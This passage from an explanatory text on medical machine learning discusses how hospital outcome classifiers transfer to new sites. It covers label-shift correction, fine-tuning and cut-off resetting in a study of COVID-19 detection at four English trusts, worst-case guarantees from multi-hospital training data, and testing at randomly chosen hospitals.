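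To correct for label shift, the developer may need only the local rate of the outcome from the new hospital. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues correct their predictions with the local rate of antibiotic resistance, using the same log-odds adjustment as for a change in the frequency of pneumonia. They tested the correction by leaving out one centre at a time. In the five cases where the local rate differed from the training rate by at least three percentage points, the correction reduced the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.061 to 0.037. The test used the actual rate among the test patients, whereas a real hospital would have to rely on past records.

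### A small labelled sample from the new hospital

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared ways for a hospital to adopt a model trained elsewhere. The models detected COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs at four English hospital trusts. The researchers applied each trust's model at the other trusts, first unchanged and then after fine-tuning its weights on local patients. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the outside models.

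| Trust | Outside model, unchanged | Outside model, fine-tuned | Model trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

Fine-tuning helped at every trust, but the sample it used was not always small. It used half of each trust's training data, which was more than 11,000 patients at Portsmouth and about 350 at Bedfordshire. The fine-tuned models beat the local one only at Bedfordshire, as one would expect where local data are scarce. But only 29 patients in Bedfordshire's test set had COVID-19, so the difference could be due to chance.

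Resetting the cut-off is simpler and needs no access to the model's weights. Yang and colleagues wanted each model to detect 85% of cases, but models from other sites, used unchanged, detected only 67% on average at Portsmouth. Choosing a new cut-off with labelled Portsmouth patients raised this to 79% and did not change the AUROC.

A model trained on data from all four trusts did worse than the unchanged outside models at three of them and about the same at Birmingham. Data preparation may partly explain this. The researchers rescaled the pooled training data as a single set but rescaled each trust's test data separately, so a value of zero meant the average across all trusts in training and the average at that one trust in testing. Also, all the Oxford training patients without COVID-19 came from before the pandemic.

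A small labelled sample from another site can also be used to test the classifier. In the running example, the combined rule is 84.5% accurate at the training hospital and 60.5% accurate at a hospital that uses its scanners the opposite way. With 100 labelled patients from the second hospital, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about five percentage points, so the developer would almost certainly notice the drop. Training a new classifier would usually take far more patients, so a developer who can get only a little outside data should probably use it for testing first.

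### What any number of hospitals can guarantee

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, ask what data from well-resourced hospitals can guarantee about a hospital that supplied none. They choose a maximum error β and eliminate every candidate predictor that exceeds it at any training site. They assume that at least one candidate does better than this everywhere, with an error of at most α. Without an assumption linking the old sites to the new one, the data give no reason to prefer one surviving predictor to another. The learned classifier f therefore only has to do about as well at the new site Q as the worst survivor g:

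$$R_Q(f)\le\max_{g\ \text{survives}}R_Q(g)+\varepsilon.$$

Here R is the error rate and ε is a small allowance.

In the two-feature example with β at 30%, X1 is right 75% of the time at every hospital. If X2 is right 80% to 90% of the time at every training hospital, following X1 and following X2 both survive, whether there are two training hospitals or a hundred. At a new hospital where X2 is right only 10% of the time, the worst surviving rule is wrong at least 90% of the time, so the guarantee is useless. Adding one training hospital where X2 is right half the time eliminates every rule except following X1.

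Even then, the guarantee depends on X1 still being right 75% of the time at the new hospital, which no training data can show. An invariance method could choose X1 without the extra hospital, because X2's accuracy varies between 80% and 90%. But it has to assume that relations stable at the training hospitals will remain stable elsewhere.

Dwork and colleagues also calculate how many labelled patients their guarantee requires in the worst case. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total over k hospitals is

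$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\,k\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big),$$

where d measures the flexibility of the set of candidate predictors and δ is the allowed probability of failure. If a predictor may exceed the error limit at a share γ of the hospitals, 1/γ replaces k. With 1,000 hospitals and γ = 1%, this cuts the requirement by a factor of ten. The price is a weaker guarantee, because more predictors survive.

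They also prove that a small labelled sample from the new hospital does not reduce the number of patients needed from the old ones unless it is large enough to train a classifier by itself. This is consistent with the benefits of fine-tuning at the English trusts, because the theorem concerns the hardest possible set of hospitals, while the trusts were similar enough for an outside model to be a good starting point.

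Testing at several hospitals can provide a statistical guarantee if they are a random sample of the hospitals where the classifier will be used. Suppose a developer fixes a classifier and tests it at ten randomly chosen hospitals, and it performs well enough at all ten. Ignoring measurement error, the developer can be 95% confident that it would fail at no more than 26% of hospitals, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 5% would require good enough performance at all of 59 randomly chosen hospitals. But hospitals that share data are rarely a random sample. All four in the antibiotic study were US academic medical centres, and Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues state that performance in community hospitals and other countries is unknown.
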